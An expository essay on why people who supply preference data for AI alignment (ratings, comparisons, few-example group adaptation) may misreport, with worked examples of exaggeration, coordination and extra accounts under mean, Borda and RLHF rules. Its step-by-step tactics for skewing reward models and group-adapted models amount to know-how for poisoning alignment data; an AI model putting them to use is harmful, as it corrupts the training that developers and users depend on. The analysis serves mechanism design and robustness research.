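# Incentives to misreport preferences when AI systems adapt to stated group views

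## How AI systems adapt to stated preferences, and what counts as misreporting

Many AI systems behave partly according to what people say they want. A company may pay people to compare two answers, ask users to rate a reply, or survey the public on how a chatbot should handle a political question, and then adjust the system to fit the responses. A participant is anyone whose stated preferences feed into such a system. A preference report is the rating, comparison, ranking, vote or written statement that a participant gives. An adaptation scheme is the procedure that turns these reports into behaviour. Participants who know roughly how a scheme works can sometimes get an outcome they like better by reporting something other than what they think.

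Economists have studied the misreporting of preferences in elections and auctions for decades. The problem came into AI largely through pluralistic alignment, research that tries to serve people who disagree rather than average their views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort this research by three aims: covering the range of views people hold, following one specified perspective faithfully, and reproducing how often a population gives each answer. All of it needs data from people who want different things, which gives them a reason to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the work assumed the reports were truthful.

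When an AI system adapts to one person and affects only that person, it is fairly safe to assume that they report their preferences honestly. The assumption is less safe when several people share the result. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that aligning the system then becomes a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

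### One report in three schemes

One question in *CoVal* (2026), a dataset by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, is whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Suppose a participant, Ana, sees two answers. Answer A sets out the arguments on both sides, and Answer B argues that it would help. She prefers A and reports that preference.

In pooled training, developers combine her report with everyone else's. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preference data and use it to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score those answers with the reward model, and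 adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, but it is still the main way of fitting a model to human preferences.

The link between Ana's choice and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

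The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If the data contained only 100 participants' choices between A and B, and 70 of them chose A, the best-fitting difference would be about 0.85. If Ana, one of the 70, had chosen B instead, it would be about 0.80. In practice, the reward model scores answers by their features, so her report also slightly shifts the scores of even-handed answers to other questions.

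A scheme can instead make a separate adjustment for each group. Developers may show a fixed model a few of the group's reports, called context examples, and have it predict what the group would want in other cases. Wu and Bodhwani cite SPICA as an example, a method that puts group-aware preference examples into the model's input. Ana's report might be one of four or five examples representing everyone in her region or age bracket, so it probably has far more influence than one comparison among many thousands. Developers can also train a model to adapt to groups, as in Group Preference Optimization, which learns from feedback specific to each group. The same idea works for individuals. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) presents a method that compares possible responses on fine-grained attributes and adapts to one user from a few examples. People outside a group may also care about the result. Stanford's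 *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls preferences about what other people receive "nosy", and these are common when the question is what a chatbot should be willing to tell anyone.

The remaining route is to revise the text that sets out how a model should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It developed proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for places where participants disagreed with the Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that brought an automated reading of the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the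 responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and dropped the rest.

Ana's report has a less predictable effect here than in pooled training. Her ranking matters in the automated version, while her stated reasons matter more in the researcher's version. In both, someone or something has to interpret what she meant. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

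*CoVal* draws on the same study but records participants' preferences as a list of criteria. People rated statements such as "present arguments for and against" from −10 to 10, to show whether they favored or opposed each one and how strongly, and they could add their own criteria. The shorter version of the dataset reduces these to about four compatible criteria per prompt. Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers under a written set of principles, also replaces many small judgments with a short text. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that this leaves open whose principles are included and which take priority when they conflict.

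### Utility, welfare and safe honesty

We need a measure of what Ana gets before we can say that she gains by misreporting. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. For example, a person's utility might be 3 for the balanced answer and 1 for the one-sided answer. Social welfare is the average utility of all participants, so if three people get utilities of 3, 1 and −1 from the same answer, its social welfare is 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat this average as what a good scheme should maximise. Comparing social welfare with and without a misreport shows whether the misreport leaves the group as a whole worse off or only shifts benefits between its members.

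An aggregation rule is the part of a scheme that combines many reports into one result. Given ratings of 2, 3 and 4, the mean and the median are both 3. If the third person reports 10 instead of 4, the mean rises to 5 but the median stays at 3.

A scheme has an aggregation rule even when nobody chose one. An and Du describe a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people with differing, unrecorded views amounts to a Borda count, the voting rule that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. The Stanford chapter draws a similar connection for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the chapter, the match can fail when some kinds of answer appear in the comparisons more often than others, or when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula.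 The Borda count is therefore a useful first approximation to what pooled training does, but I would not rely on it for exact predictions about a deployed system.

Some rules work well only when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one best point on a scale and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, someone whose ideal answer is 200 words prefers 300 words to 400, and 150 to 100.

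A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The simplest example is a majority vote between two answers, where voting for the answer you like less can only help it win. An approximately strategyproof rule allows a gain but caps it at a small stated amount, such as 0.1 on Ana's utility scale. Both guarantees cover only one person acting alone, not two people who plan their reports together. With three or more options, even the guarantee for one person requires considerable trade-offs.

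### Four kinds of misreport

A misreport is a report that a participant makes to change the outcome and that differs from their true preference. Exaggeration keeps the direction of the preference but overstates its strength. For example, Ana cares moderately about balance, at 4 out of 10, but reports 10.

How much she gains from this depends on the scheme. In the full version of *CoVal*, a criterion's score before the final scaling is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant adds a criterion, only that participant rates it, so a rating of 10 gives it a score of 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets the same score. Hitzig and colleagues use these scores to compare models, so their participants had little reason to inflate their ratings. Participants would have more reason to do so if a company used the same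 formula to train a model.

Labelers have less room to exaggerate when they choose between answers instead of rating them. Lambert reports that developers who gather graded preferences usually reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta included a term for preference strength when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Labelers can still exaggerate by choosing too consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose true scores for two answers differ by 1 picks the less-liked answer in about 27 of 100 similar comparisons. Someone who picks the favourite all 100 times has reported a much stronger preference, even though no single choice looks odd. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by this overall pattern of choices, so a dishonest labeler is one who answers as if they had a reward function other than their own.

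People may be able to exaggerate their preferences without making a false statement. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate over policy on people's behalf. Agents instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence, so a participant could gain influence by changing how their agent behaves while still describing their views accurately.

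Reversing a preference means reporting that the worse of two options is the better. It helps a participant when the option she lowers is a serious rival to her favorite and the option she raises has no chance of winning. For example, five participants could use a Borda count to rank A, B and a third answer, C, which declines to discuss basic income. Three of them rank B first, then A, then C. Ana and one ally rank A first, then B, then C. If everyone reports honestly, B beats A by 8 points to 7. If Ana moves C above B, B loses a point and ties with A.

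Coordination means that several participants agree on what to report. If Ana's ally makes the same switch, A wins outright, which neither of them could have achieved alone.

The last kind of misreporting is submitting a ranking more than once through extra accounts. If Ana opens two more accounts and submits her honest ranking from all three, A wins as well. Each ranking is true, but together they falsely imply that three people hold it.

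| Reports submitted | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 7 | 8 | 0 | B wins |
| Ana ranks C above B | 7 | 7 | 1 | Tie |
| Ana and her ally both rank C above B | 7 | 6 | 2 | A wins |
| All rankings honest, Ana has two extra accounts | 11 | 10 | 0 | A wins |

These kinds of misreporting overlap. Under a Borda count, Ana's reversal of B and C also exaggerates her preference for A over B, because it widens the reported gap between them from one place to two. Groups can also gain influence in a way that resembles using extra accounts. Wu and Bodhwani observe that when a system gives every perspective equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence without changing anyone's opinion.

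Protecting against one kind of misreporting does not protect against the others. The Stanford chapter discusses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the cost their participation imposes on everyone else. This makes honest reporting the best strategy for anyone acting alone, but people who collude or use fake identities can still manipulate the outcome.

### Strategic, malicious and careless reports

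Ana is a strategic participant. She misreports only to get an outcome she prefers, and she would have no reason to lie under a rule where honesty served her at least as well. An attacker wants the system to fail or to harm others, and no change in the rule will make honest reporting attractive to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their own work from research on adversarial corruption along these lines. Researchers who study corruption typically assume that an adversary controls some fraction of the data, in several cases by flipping preferences, and ask how well training holds up. Those who study strategic reports ask what each person stands to gain from misreporting, and try to design rules that remove that gain. Strategic misreporting can still do as much damage as an attack.

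Many inaccurate reports are unintentional. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Fatigue and habit also cause errors. Random errors partly cancel out in a large pool, but a shared bias toward confident prose does not. In a scheme with only five context examples, one mistaken example is a fifth of the evidence.

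People can also have an incentive to be careless. The Stanford chapter describes a study by Hartline and colleagues in which students graded each other's work and earned credit for accuracy. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave everyone 80% could get an accuracy score of 96%. Such a student responds to incentives, as Ana does, but wants to save effort rather than influence the grades.

Other participants have no settled view to misreport. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists ways real preferences differ from the theory behind reward models. They drift during and after labeling, they depend on context and framing, and on complex questions they can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A person who would have answered differently an hour later has not lied. Disagreement is not a sign of error or strategy either, since two reasonable people can compare the same answers and prefer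 different ones.

Motive is hard to infer from the data, because a comparison that favours B over A looks the same whether it comes from a sincere supporter of B, a tactician, a saboteur or someone who clicked the wrong button. Data cleaning mostly catches careless responses. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove written criteria that ignored the instructions (such as "+1"), contradicted themselves, were unclear or had little to do with the prompt. A clear and relevant criterion with an inflated rating of 10 would pass all of these checks.

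## Working out who gains from misreporting

To find out who gains from misreporting, a designer can model the scheme as a game. The model specifies the participants, the reports each may submit, the rule that turns reports into behaviour, and what each participant wants from that behaviour. It also covers what participants know about one another's reports and who is affected by the result. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no participant can gain by changing only their own. If honest reporting is not an equilibrium, at least one participant can gain by misreporting when the others are honest.

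Kleine Buening and colleagues describe RLHF as a game in which each labeler judges a fixed set of comparisons. Each labeler values answers by their features, with personal weights, but can choose different weights to answer by. Utility depends on what the finished system does, so a labeler is willing to distort the reward model's scores if that changes which answers the system gives.

One of their examples has two labelers and two possible answers. Suppose the first labeler cares only about cited sources and the second only about plain language. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while Answer B scores 0.75 on sources and 0 on plain language. If both labelers report honestly, A has an average utility of 0.5 and B has 0.375, so a scheme that maximises social welfare picks A. If the first labeler instead answers as if she disliked plain language as much as she likes sources, her reported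 utility for A drops to 0, A's reported average drops to 0.25, and B wins. She gains 0.25 and the other labeler loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can reduce social welfare from near its maximum to near zero by claiming a strong preference about a feature that neither she nor anyone else cares about. This worst case requires a feature that happens to separate the answer she wants from the answer everyone else wants.

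The list of participants should contain the people who will report, who may differ from the public the scheme is meant to serve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may have ideological motives, and that the platform's contracting process affects who the labelers are.

### The mean rule with five members

*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives the example of colleagues who set the office air conditioning to the average of their requests. Anyone who expects the room to be too cold will ask for a higher temperature than they want.

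Suppose five people share a chatbot and must decide how cautious it should be with medical questions, from 0 (answer everything directly) to 100 (always refer the user to a doctor). Their ideal points are 5, 30, 35, 38 and 42, and each likes an outcome less the further it is from their ideal. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 30 and the median is 35.

The member at 42 would like a more cautious chatbot. The other four reports add up to 108, so she would have to report 102 to bring the mean to 42. She reports 100, the highest value allowed, and the mean rises to 41.6. That is too high for the member at 38, who cuts his report to 20 and brings the mean to 38. The table shows what happens if the members keep taking turns in this order, from the highest ideal point to the lowest. Each member chooses the best reply to the others' current reports.

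| Ideal point | Honest report | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 38 | 38 | 20 | 65 | 85 | 90 |
| 42 | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Mean** | **30** | **29** | **34** | **37** | **38** |

After the fourth round, no member can get a better result by changing his report. The member at 42 wants more caution but already reports the maximum of 100, and the three lowest members want less but already report the minimum of 0. The member at 38 has exactly what he wants. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, proved that under averaging rules such a sequence of best replies ends in an equilibrium from any starting point.

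Renault and Trannoy (2011) describe the general pattern in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*. Every report moves the mean, so a member whose ideal point is above the outcome gains by raising their report until it reaches the top of the scale. Likewise, a member whose ideal point is below the outcome gains by lowering their report to the bottom. Only a member whose ideal point equals the outcome has a reason to report anything in between, so if all the ideal points differ, there is at most one such member.

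They also give a shortcut to the outcome. For five members, it is the median of their five ideal points and the fixed points 20, 40, 60 and 80. These fixed points are the means that result when one, two, three or four members report 100 and the rest report 0. In order, the nine numbers are 5, 20, 30, 35, 38, 40, 42, 60 and 80, so the outcome is 38. In a very large group with equal weights, the outcome is the point y at which y% of members want more than y.

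The outcome rises from 30 to 38 because the member at 42 can raise her report by 58 points, while the member at 5 can lower his by only 5. When the average ideal point is near one end of the scale, people closer to the middle have more room to exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy work out how far this can go in a large group. If m is the average ideal point on a scale from 0 to 1, then

1 − √(1 − m) ≤ equilibrium outcome ≤ √m

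On the 100-point scale, the outcome can fall anywhere from about 16 to 55 when the average ideal point is 30, and from about 29 to 71 when it is 50.

Compared with honest reporting, the equilibrium moves the outcome 2 points closer to the member at 35, 8 points closer to the members at 38 and 42, and 8 points farther from the other two. The average distance from the members' ideal points falls slightly, from 10 to 9.6, but the average squared distance rises from about 172 to 236, because squaring gives more weight to the member at 5, who was already far from the outcome. Whether the group is worse off therefore depends on how bad one large distance is compared with several small ones.

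Misreporting damages the record of opinion more clearly. Four of the five members have ideal points within 12 points of each other, but the reports show three people at 0 and two at or near 100. A developer who used these reports as context examples would show the model a sharp split in a group that mostly agrees. The same problem would affect a system that tries to reproduce the spread of views in a population.

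To play this way, each member only has to guess whether the outcome will fall above or below their ideal point. Renault and Trannoy cite their earlier finding that, in a large population, the equilibrium outcome is the same whether or not people know each other's preferences. The calculation gets harder when the group sets several linked quantities at once. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, explain that dividing a fixed budget among three or more projects can produce several equilibria, some of them worse for everyone than another available division. In their laboratory test, people reported extreme preferences mainly when the best strategy was easy to identify.

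Louis and colleagues prove that discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging leaves the incentive to misreport in place, unless the trimming removes everything except the median. They look for equilibria in which no coalition of members can gain by changing their reports together. In the five-member example, when one report is dropped from each end, the members report 0, 0, 5, 100 and 100. The three remaining reports average 35, which is the median ideal point, but the members' reports are as polarised as before.

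### Within a group, between groups and towards outsiders

If only the five members use the adapted model, the group as a whole gains nothing by lying, though individual members can still gain at one another's expense. A scheme that picks the best outcome for the group according to its reports already does so when the reports are honest, so members can't do better by agreeing on false ones. This assumes that the scheme optimises what the group cares about and that the model responds correctly to the reports. In the example, the average plain distance could fall slightly even though members lied, because the mean minimises squared distance. And if a model reacts too weakly to its context examples, a group might get closer to what it wants by overstating its views.

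When several groups share one model, each has a reason to overstate its preferences. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies parties that train a shared model by sending updates computed from their own data, which a server then averages. The parties are not rivals, and each only wants the model to work well on its own data. In one example, four parties have ideal settings of 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third party's losses grow three times as fast as the others'. Honest training settles at 1.25. If the first party triples its updates, training settles at about 0.94, and the squared distance from that party's ideal falls from 1.56 to 0.88. The model also moves towards the second and fourth parties, so they benefit without lying. The third party loses more than the other three gain combined.

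The temptation to misreport depends on how much the parties' aims differ. Chakarov and colleagues find that parties with the same aim have no harmful incentive, since each wants the most accurate estimate the pool can provide. A party with noisy data also has less reason to exaggerate, because it relies on the others to correct its errors. When aims differ widely, everyone exaggerates and the errors are larger than under honest reporting.

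Sharing a model with another group also changes how people report. Suppose the five members now share the chatbot with five people whose ideal points are 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and the mean of all ten reports sets its behaviour. In equilibrium, everyone in the first group reports 0, everyone in the second reports 100, and the outcome is 50. The member at 42, who reported 100 when she was trying to raise her own group's mean, now reports 0. Her preference has not changed, but a designer who compared her two reports could easily conclude that it had.

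A group may also care what outsiders think its members want. A region might want a legislature to see it as united, or want other groups to see its position as the moderate one. The report that best creates this impression can differ from the one that would give the group the best model. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) shows how one person can shift a published summary of opinion. In its example, 27 people have preferred room temperatures between 11°C and 39°C, and an algorithm summarises these with three values, chosen to minimise the total squared distance from each person's preference to the nearest value. If everyone reports honestly, the three values are 15°C, 25°C and 35°C.

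Someone who wants 32°C now claims to want 55°C. That is so far from everyone else's answer that the algorithm gives it its own representative value, leaving two for the other 26 people. The summary becomes 17.86°C, 32.75°C and 55°C. The apparent middle position has moved from 25°C to almost exactly what the liar wants, which may sway people who are guided by the middle position.

The liar needs close knowledge of the other reports to get the lie right, since a claim of 54°C gives 15, 25.6 and 38.25, which is little use to them. Publishing the number of people behind each value would also help counter the lie, because readers would see that only one person reported 55°C. Minimising plain distance rather than squared distance gives 15, 25 and 36 after the same lie. Behrens and colleagues hypothesise that summaries written by language models could reward extreme claims in a similar way.

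This kind of misreporting can be discouraged if the same reports also control the group's own model, because misleading reports would make that model serve the group worse. A scheme that collects separate reports for publication removes this deterrent. Outsiders may also learn to discount what they read, which would make misreporting less useful. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, describe a classic model by Crawford and Sobel in which the receiver allows for the sender's known bias, and the sender ends up conveying only a rough range. Discounting would also hurt honest groups, because readers would discount their accounts too.

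### When exaggerations cancel

People exaggerate partly to get their way and partly to offset the exaggeration they expect from others. Rausser and colleagues separate these two motives. In their model, each participant privately knows one part of the truth, as when one member of a hiring committee checks a candidate's research and another checks the teaching. Everyone wants the decision to follow the true average plus some personal bias, and everyone knows the others' biases. If there were no limits on reports, the best report for one of n participants would be

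what she found + n × her bias + the total amount by which she expects the others to understate

With ten participants, someone who wants the average to come out 2 points too high adds 20 to her report. If she expects the others to understate by 15 points in total, she adds another 15.

Misreporting can escalate forever. If one participant wants the average 1 point above the truth and another wants it 1 point below, the first adds 2 to her report. The second subtracts 4 from his, 2 for his own bias and 2 to cancel her change. She then increases her addition to 6, he subtracts 8, and so on. Rausser and colleagues prove that their game has no equilibrium in which each participant follows a definite strategy unless the reports have a limit on at least one side.

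With limits in place, exaggerations from evenly matched sides can cancel out. The ten people sharing a chatbot reach 50, the same as their honest mean. Rausser and colleagues get a similar result when each participant has a counterpart with the opposite bias and the scale is symmetric, but the exaggerations cancel only on average. Individual outcomes still miss the truth because reports bunch at the ends of the scale. Participants who know each other's biases can adjust for an ordinary exaggeration. They learn less from a report at the very end of the scale, because many different findings would have produced it.

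Misreports stop cancelling out when one side understands the game better. Suppose the five people with higher ideal points answer honestly because none of them has thought about strategy, while the other five play strategically. Four of the strategic members report 0, the member whose ideal point is 42 reports 70, and the outcome falls from 50 to 42. In the original group of five, if only the member at 42 were strategic and the others stayed honest, she could pull the mean to 41.6, nearly her ideal.

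It also fails when the sides are unequal in number. Suppose 60 people have an ideal point of 40 and 40 people have an ideal point of 60. Honest reports average 48, a compromise that leans towards the majority. In equilibrium, everyone in the minority reports 100 and everyone in the majority reports 0, so the mean is 40, exactly what the majority wants. With 50 people on each side, both honest and strategic reporting would give 50.

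### What limits on the reporting scale do

Limits stop the escalation, but where they are set can decide who wins. The table applies Renault and Trannoy's equilibrium to the original five members with different scales.

| Allowed reports | Equilibrium reports, from lowest ideal point to highest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 | 20, 20, 20, 60, 60 | 36 |
| 0 to 100 | 0, 0, 0, 90, 100 | 38 |
| 0 to 200 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 200 | 40 |
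| 0 and up, no upper limit | 0, 0, 0, 0, 210 | 42 |
| −100 to 200 | −100, −100, −25, 200, 200 | 35 |

Raising only the upper limit favours the people who want more, and removing it gives the member at 42 exactly the outcome she wants. Rausser and colleagues likewise find in their model that when only one side of the scale is open, the participant with the strongest bias in that direction gets her ideal outcome on average. Widening the scale by the same amount in both directions brings this group's outcome to its median.

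The narrow scale from 20 to 60 leaves less room for exaggeration. Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the permitted votes for this reason, as Italy, Portugal and Spain do when taxpayers direct part of their taxes. But the limits also prevent some people from reporting honestly. The member at 5 has to report at least 20, so even if everyone reported as honestly as the scale allowed, the mean would be 33 instead of 30.

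Rausser and colleagues are more sceptical of narrow scales. In their symmetric model, widening a scale that is too narrow for some honest reports makes every participant better off. Once the scale covers all honest reports, widening it further changes nobody's expected payoff, because participants exaggerate just enough to offset the change. That result relies on participants knowing each other's biases, which is more plausible in a small committee than among thousands of anonymous labelers.

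A choice between two answers is the narrowest scale, since it records which answer a labeler prefers but not how strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote if labelers always pick the answer they prefer, and so can misreport only which one that is. The gap between RLHF and this rule shrinks exponentially as labelers' preferences become more decisive on the questions the deployed model will face. The result does not cover labelers whose choices vary from one comparison to the next, since they can still exaggerate by choosing too consistently.

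## Measuring how far a few examples move the system

A participant has little reason to misreport if her report barely changes the system's behaviour. Leverage is how far changing or adding one report can move that behaviour. It tends to be high when a system adapts to a group from a few context examples, because each report is then a large share of the evidence.

A simple formula gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose a scheme starts from a prior, a guess about the group made before any member reports, and blends it with the average of m reports:

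estimate = (m × average report + λ × prior) / (m + λ)

The prior counts as much as λ reports. If one person overstates her report by 40 points, the estimate moves by 40 / (m + λ), where m is the number of reports. With λ = 5, that is 4 points for five reports and about 0.2 for 200. This is an illustration, and none of the systems described below works exactly this way.

| Number of reports | One person overstates by 40, no prior | One person overstates by 40, λ = 5 | A fifth of the group overstates by 40, λ = 5 |
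|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.8 |

Collecting more reports limits how far one person can move the system by misreporting alone. But if a fixed fraction of the group misreports, their effect grows with the number of reports, because the prior counts for less.

A prior reduces a member's leverage but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The five members who share a medical chatbot have ideal points that average 30. If the others report honestly, the member at 42 can pull the plain mean to 41.6 by reporting 100. With a prior of 30 and λ = 5, the same report brings the outcome only to 35.8, but she still does best by reporting 100, the end of the scale.

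The prior can also give a whole group a reason to exaggerate. If the prior were 50 instead of 30, five honest reports would produce an outcome of 40, and the members would have to report an average of 10 to get the 30 they want. Groups that differ most from the general population have the most to gain from exaggerating.

Sometimes the prior itself comes from participants. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) presents a tutoring system that chooses among six teaching styles and learns its prior from earlier users' sessions. If the prior in the formula were the average of 100 earlier users, one user who overstated by 40 would move the prior by 0.4 and the estimate for every later group of five by 0.2.

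### How Group Preference Optimization generalises

The formula estimates one quantity from reports about that same quantity. Few-example schemes usually go further and predict a group's views on questions it never answered. An early example is Group Preference Optimization (GPO), in which a small separate predictor works alongside a fixed language model. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, built it in four steps:

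1. They ran each survey question, joined to one of its answer options, through the language model and averaged the model's internal representations of the text. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the text is about.
2. They paired each embedding with the share of a group that chose that option. If 25% of a group chose the first option, its score was 0.25.
3. They trained the predictor across many groups. In each round they picked a group, split its questions at random into two sets, and had the predictor use the shares in one set to predict those in the other. The predictor gradually learned which answers tend to go together.
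4. For a new group, they supplied the shares for a few context questions and had the predictor estimate the rest. This step involves no further training.

The predictions can then serve as a reward model for choosing among the language model's possible replies.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 500 contentious survey questions with 22 US groups, defined by traits such as income, religion and party, and on 2,554 questions with 14 countries. Both times they trained the predictor on some of the groups and tested it on the others, using 15 context examples with one language model and 20 with a larger one. GPO's predictions matched the real answers better than the strongest alternative's did, by 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. On the US questions, putting the examples into the language model's prompt worked worse than giving the model no information about the group.

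Because the inputs are survey shares, each respondent counts once per question. In a group of 200, one person who switches an answer moves a share by half a percentage point, just as in an opinion poll. The switch has more influence here than in a poll because the answers to 15 or 20 questions determine the predictions for hundreds of others. The predictor has no other information about the group. When Zhao and colleagues added a description of the group, the predictions got slightly worse.

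### A strategic answer to the context questions

Suppose 20 people answer five context questions about whether a chatbot should answer directly or refer the user to a doctor. The questions concern diet, exercise, sleep, headaches and rashes. The designer wants to predict what the group would want for questions about medicines. GPO's predictor is far more complicated than a straight line, but suppose this one has learned from other groups that

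predicted share wanting referral for medicines = 10% + 0.8 × average share wanting referral on the context questions

Of the group's 100 answers, 48 favour referral. The prediction is therefore 48.4%, and a chatbot that follows the predicted majority will answer questions about medicines directly.

One member strongly wants referral for medicines. She also wants it for headaches and rashes, and said so. She would prefer direct answers on diet, exercise and sleep, but cares little about them. If she asks for referral on all five, the count rises to 51, the prediction rises to 50.8%, and the chatbot starts referring people who ask about medicines.

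If the group had voted on medicines directly, she would have had one vote and no reason to cast it dishonestly. The context questions let her gain influence beyond that one vote by misreporting her views on subjects that matter less to her. In a group of 2,000, the same three switches would move the prediction by only 0.024 points.

She has to know which of her answers the predictor connects with medicines. Public survey data would probably give her a fair idea, because predictors of this kind learn their correlations from such data. If she guessed wrong, she could shift other predictions in directions she dislikes.

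When a system trains on each group's most common answer instead of the share who gave each answer, one person's leverage depends on how close the split is. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to prefer the most common answer over the alternatives, and uses a question only if more than 30 members of the group answered it. One misreport usually has no effect, because the most common answer stays the same. But if 31 people split 16 to 15, one person switching sides can reverse the training example. Average leverage across questions would therefore look low, even if one misreport could change the result on a few close ones.

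### Methods that learn from one person

Many newer methods adapt to an individual, who supplies all the evidence. A designer could apply them to a group by treating it as one user, and their results show how far a few answers can move the system.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to adapt to a user from four or eight comparisons between answers. Eight two-way choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, so changing one choice can place a person in a different category. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then bases its reply on that description. Adding this step raised its win rate over an unadapted model from 82.6% to 90.3% with simulated users. One misleading choice could distort the description and every later reply based on it, although an auditor could read the description. In a test with 50 real people and no written description,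 participants preferred the adapted replies to the unadapted model's 68% of the time.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats a person's taste as a weighted sum of a few basic qualities, such as conciseness and formality, and estimates only the weights. A penalty on large weights acts much like the prior in the formula. The researchers estimated the weights for 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons each, and the volunteers preferred the adapted replies to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time.

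Their system can also choose each comparison to be as informative as possible given the person's earlier answers. In a test on existing preference data, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. This saves people time, but it can also give each false answer more influence. *FaST* (2025) instead uses a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions to train one model per user. Members of a group could more easily coordinate their answers to a fixed questionnaire.

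### When reversed reports change little

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, came close to measuring leverage directly. They studied reward models that read a user's past comparisons as part of the prompt, and reversed the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons. The reversed labels described someone with the opposite tastes, yet only about 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

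The models were still using the examples. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, and made little use of which answer the user preferred.

Their own method uses the comparisons to adjust a small set of the model's weights. Reversing the labels changed about 78% of this method's correct predictions. The method was also more accurate on new comparisons, at 75% against 53% for the prompt-based model in one test where guessing gives 50%. The prompt-based models were hard to mislead because they learned little from honest reports, so their low leverage was not a security feature.

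Under this method, adding more reports may not dilute a false one in the way the formula suggests. In Wang and colleagues' simplified analysis, each comparison adds its own term to the adjustment, and the total is not divided by the number of comparisons. Reversing one comparison therefore changes the adjustment by the same amount however many others there are, though that amount becomes a smaller share of the total.

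Wang and colleagues also retested GPO on comparisons from artificially constructed users and found accuracies between 50% and 57%. This task differs from predicting survey shares, so the result does not refute the 2023 findings, but it suggests that a designer should not expect GPO's survey results to carry over to comparisons between chatbot replies.

Tests with random errors can make a scheme look safer than it is, because a strategic participant, unlike random error, pushes in the same direction every time. In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a method that learns from a user's comparisons during a conversation. When they flipped 30% of the feedback at random, its score for matching the user's taste fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. It fell to 0.610 with half the feedback flipped and to 0.493 with 90% flipped, still above the 0.451 of an untrained version. Pooled training can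 also withstand many random errors. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the experimenters had to swap between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward model's signal.

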